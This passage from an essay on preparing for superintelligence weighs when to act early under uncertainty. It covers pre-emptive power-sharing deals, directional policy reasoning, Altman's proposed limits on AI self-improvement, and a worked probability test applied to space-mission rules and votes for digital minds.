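In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept this reasoning for some problems. Searching for new medicines by hand makes little sense if AI will soon do it much faster. But they give several reasons why people can't leave everything until later.

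Some problems will arise before superintelligent advice is available. A group could use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country, and the group would then control any superintelligence the country built. By then it would be too late to ask that superintelligence how to restore the balance of power. People can postpone some other problems until they have advice. For example, if countries agreed not to send probes to settle space beyond the solar system for now, they could consult superintelligent advisers before deciding who may go.

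Other opportunities will close. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect negotiations over a major new agreement on outer space by around 2027, and the last agreement of comparable importance has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. Treaties take years to negotiate, and a superintelligence might not be able to speed this up much. Elections and the appointment of company directors also follow their own timetables, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may have been chosen years earlier.

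Early work can also affect what advice a superintelligence gives and who receives it. It might flatter a politician or challenge their views, depending on how its developers trained it. It might advise everyone or only a few company executives. Many civil servants can't easily use today's best models for sensitive work, and changing the rules on security and procurement takes time.

The argument for waiting is therefore sound for problems that arise late, leave time to respond and don't affect who gets the advice. Even then, it relies on a forecast that a helpful superintelligence will exist and that the people who control it will ask the right questions.

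MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the scientific and technological progress of the century after 1925 happening in ten years. They concede that even people trying hard in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the resulting problems. They don't claim to know every future problem either, so they recommend measures that improve decisions in general, along with specific measures that look good in many different futures.

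### Agreements that need ignorance

Sometimes not knowing what will happen is the reason to act now. You can insure your house against lightning only before lightning strikes it. Similarly, two countries racing towards superintelligence might agree that the winner will share power with the loser, but once one has won, it has nothing to gain from making such an agreement.

A simple model shows how the opportunity disappears. Suppose the winner will control all the world's resources, and each country values a share x of them at √x, so a quarter is worth half as much as the whole. A country with a 50% chance of winning then values the gamble at 0.5 and would accept any guaranteed share above 25%.

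| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader will accept | Least the rival will accept | Left over to bargain about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The model depends on both countries preferring a safe share to a gamble. If a government cared only about dominating the world, half the resources would be worth little to it, and there might be nothing to bargain about even at the start.

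Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* describes two other kinds of early agreement. People who don't mind risk could guarantee a minimum level of wealth to those who do, in exchange for a larger share if the world becomes very rich. Two groups that disagree about a question such as which moral view is correct could also agree to give more influence to whichever turns out to be right, with an AI they both trust as the judge.

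The two countries need very little foresight to make these agreements. They can agree without knowing who will win or what the winner will do with its power, as long as they believe that somebody may win, that there will be a great deal to share and that the winner will keep its word.

The last of these is the most doubtful. One reader of the Forethought article objected in a comment that powerful parties have often broken their agreements with weaker ones. A winner with no rivals would be particularly free to do so. Each country would need a way to bind itself before the race ends, such as military AI built to obey the agreement. Without this, the 50% left over in the first row of the table cannot be relied on.

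Early agreements are also a form of lock-in. Forethought recognises that people could sign away a vast future fortune before they understand what it is worth, in a world where they can't earn it back by working. It proposes limits on how much of their future resources people may stake, tests of whether they understand the terms, and ways to cancel agreements that were clearly misguided when people made them. Ordinary courts may not enforce early agreements at all, because contracts over income that someone merely expects to receive are typically unenforceable under common law.

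### Directions instead of plans

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn offer a way to make policy without predicting a particular future or settling which political values are right. They list ways a world with superintelligence would differ from ours, then ask how each difference should change the weight people give to various aims. Their approach works like a vector field, which assigns an arrow to every point in a space. Each point is a political outlook, and its arrow is the direction in which someone with that outlook should move.

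For example, superintelligence might discover a weapon that is cheap to build and could kill everyone, and preventing its use could require unprecedented surveillance and cooperation. If such weapons are likely, people should give global coordination more importance than they do today, even if they disagree about how much freedom countries should give up to prevent global disasters. Similarly, countries that protect digital workers from mistreatment could lose business to countries that don't, so anyone who cares about those workers has more reason than usual to want common rules.

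The method works well when the arrows agree, but less well for the speed of development. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who care greatly about their own survival have a reason to want superintelligence quickly, because it might soon make it possible to stop ageing, and a reason to go slowly, because it might kill them. Which reason is stronger depends on their age, how great they think the danger is and how much delay would reduce it. The arrows therefore point in different directions for different people, and somebody has to choose between them.

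The results are also conditional forecasts about what people should want. If no cheap doomsday weapon is possible, for example, there is one fewer reason for extra coordination. And since the method gives only the direction of a change, a government that learns it should spend more on safety doesn't learn whether to spend twice as much or a thousand times as much.

### Keeping the future predictable

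Another response is to refuse to enter a world that nobody can foresee. Altman moved towards this view in the podcast of 6 December, when he proposed limiting AI's intelligence relative to people's. Sanders reports that Altman called himself a natural accelerationist and said he had found this conclusion hard to accept. Altman was not very confident that AI could improve itself without restriction while "nothing goes wrong for people". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* that Altman also wants AI companies to agree on common limits to how fast AI can improve itself.

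According to 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese version of the interview, Altman said that people in 2000 could predict 2020 quite accurately and that people in 2020 could still roughly predict 2025, but that he can't now confidently forecast 2029. He overstates how well people in 2000 could predict 2020, since few of them expected the smartphone, the 2008 financial crisis or a pandemic that closed most of the world's schools. Still, if forecasts go out of date sooner as change speeds up, we would expect the range of prediction to shrink.

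A limit on speed would give people more time to notice and correct mistakes. A limit on the gap between AI and people would make it easier to understand what AI is doing, which matters most when nobody can be sure of its goals. Neither limit would make politics, accidents or wars easier to foresee.

It is also unclear what the second limit would apply to. AI already surpasses people in some branches of mathematics but not in other kinds of work, so there is no single gap between AI and human ability to measure. OpenAI's proof about fluid flow came from about 10,000 agents working together. A rule that capped each agent's ability would not stop a company from running a million of them, and a group of agents can be superintelligent even if no single agent is.

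Someone would also have to enforce the limit despite the competition that Vinge thought would defeat any ban. A treaty with inspections might work, but it would have to last as long as the limit was needed. Altman doesn't think this would be "a forever limit", because he expects people to become smarter too. But if the limit rises only as people become smarter, and that happens slowly, it could last for generations and delay the cures and wealth he predicts.

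MacAskill and Moorhouse also want to keep the fastest period of change manageable, but one of their suggestions would speed up progress at first. If developers improved their algorithms sooner, they would leave less room for sudden improvement later, so the explosion would start earlier and be more gradual. Whether this would work depends on how much improvement is possible in total, which nobody knows. If a great deal is possible, starting early would bring the danger closer without making it much smaller. So even people who agree that the future should stay predictable face complex cluelessness about how to achieve it.

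### A test for particular measures

Whether we can foresee enough has no general answer, because different measures need different amounts of foresight. For any one measure, a planner can list the forecasts it depends on and estimate the probability q that they are all correct. Let B be the benefit if they are, H the harm if they aren't, and C the cost of acting. The measure is worthwhile if qB − (1 − q)H is greater than C, which means that

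q > (C + H)/(B + H).

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international rule against sending missions beyond the solar system without very broad agreement. The case for the rule depends on two broad forecasts: that superintelligence would make such missions practical fairly soon, and that whoever reached a star system first could keep it. It doesn't require predicting who would want to go, or why. If the forecasts are wrong, the rule does little harm, since there would be little to restrict and countries could repeal it. It could still do some harm, for example if honest countries obeyed it while others secretly launched probes.

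Now consider a permanent constitutional right for every conscious digital mind to cast one vote. This right is a good idea only if several detailed forecasts are correct:

- People will be able to tell which digital minds are conscious.
- Copies will stay separate enough to count.
- Nobody will make copies in order to win elections.
- Digital minds will vote for their own interests and not their developers'.
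- Their interests will be of a kind that voting can protect.
- Elections will still decide who governs.

The third forecast alone is a serious problem. If a group of 1,000 minds doubled every month, it would outnumber eight billion people in less than two years.

The next table applies the test with invented values. In it, each forecast has a 70% chance of being correct, independent of the others.

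| | Consent for missions to other stars | Permanent vote for every digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if the forecasts are correct (B) | 20 | 20 |
| Harm if they are not (H) | 1 | 20 |
| Cost of acting (C) | 1 | 1 |
| Probability needed | 9.5% | 52.5% |
| Number of forecasts | 2 | 6 |
| Probability that all are correct | 49% | 12% |

The rule for space missions would still pass if each forecast had only a 31% chance of being correct. The permanent vote fails because each forecast would need about a 90% chance. Much of the difference comes from the vote being permanent. If the right to vote expired after five years unless parliament renewed it, the harm might fall from 20 to 2 and the probability needed to 13.6%, just above 12%. A little research into how to recognise consciousness or count copies could then make the temporary version worth trying.
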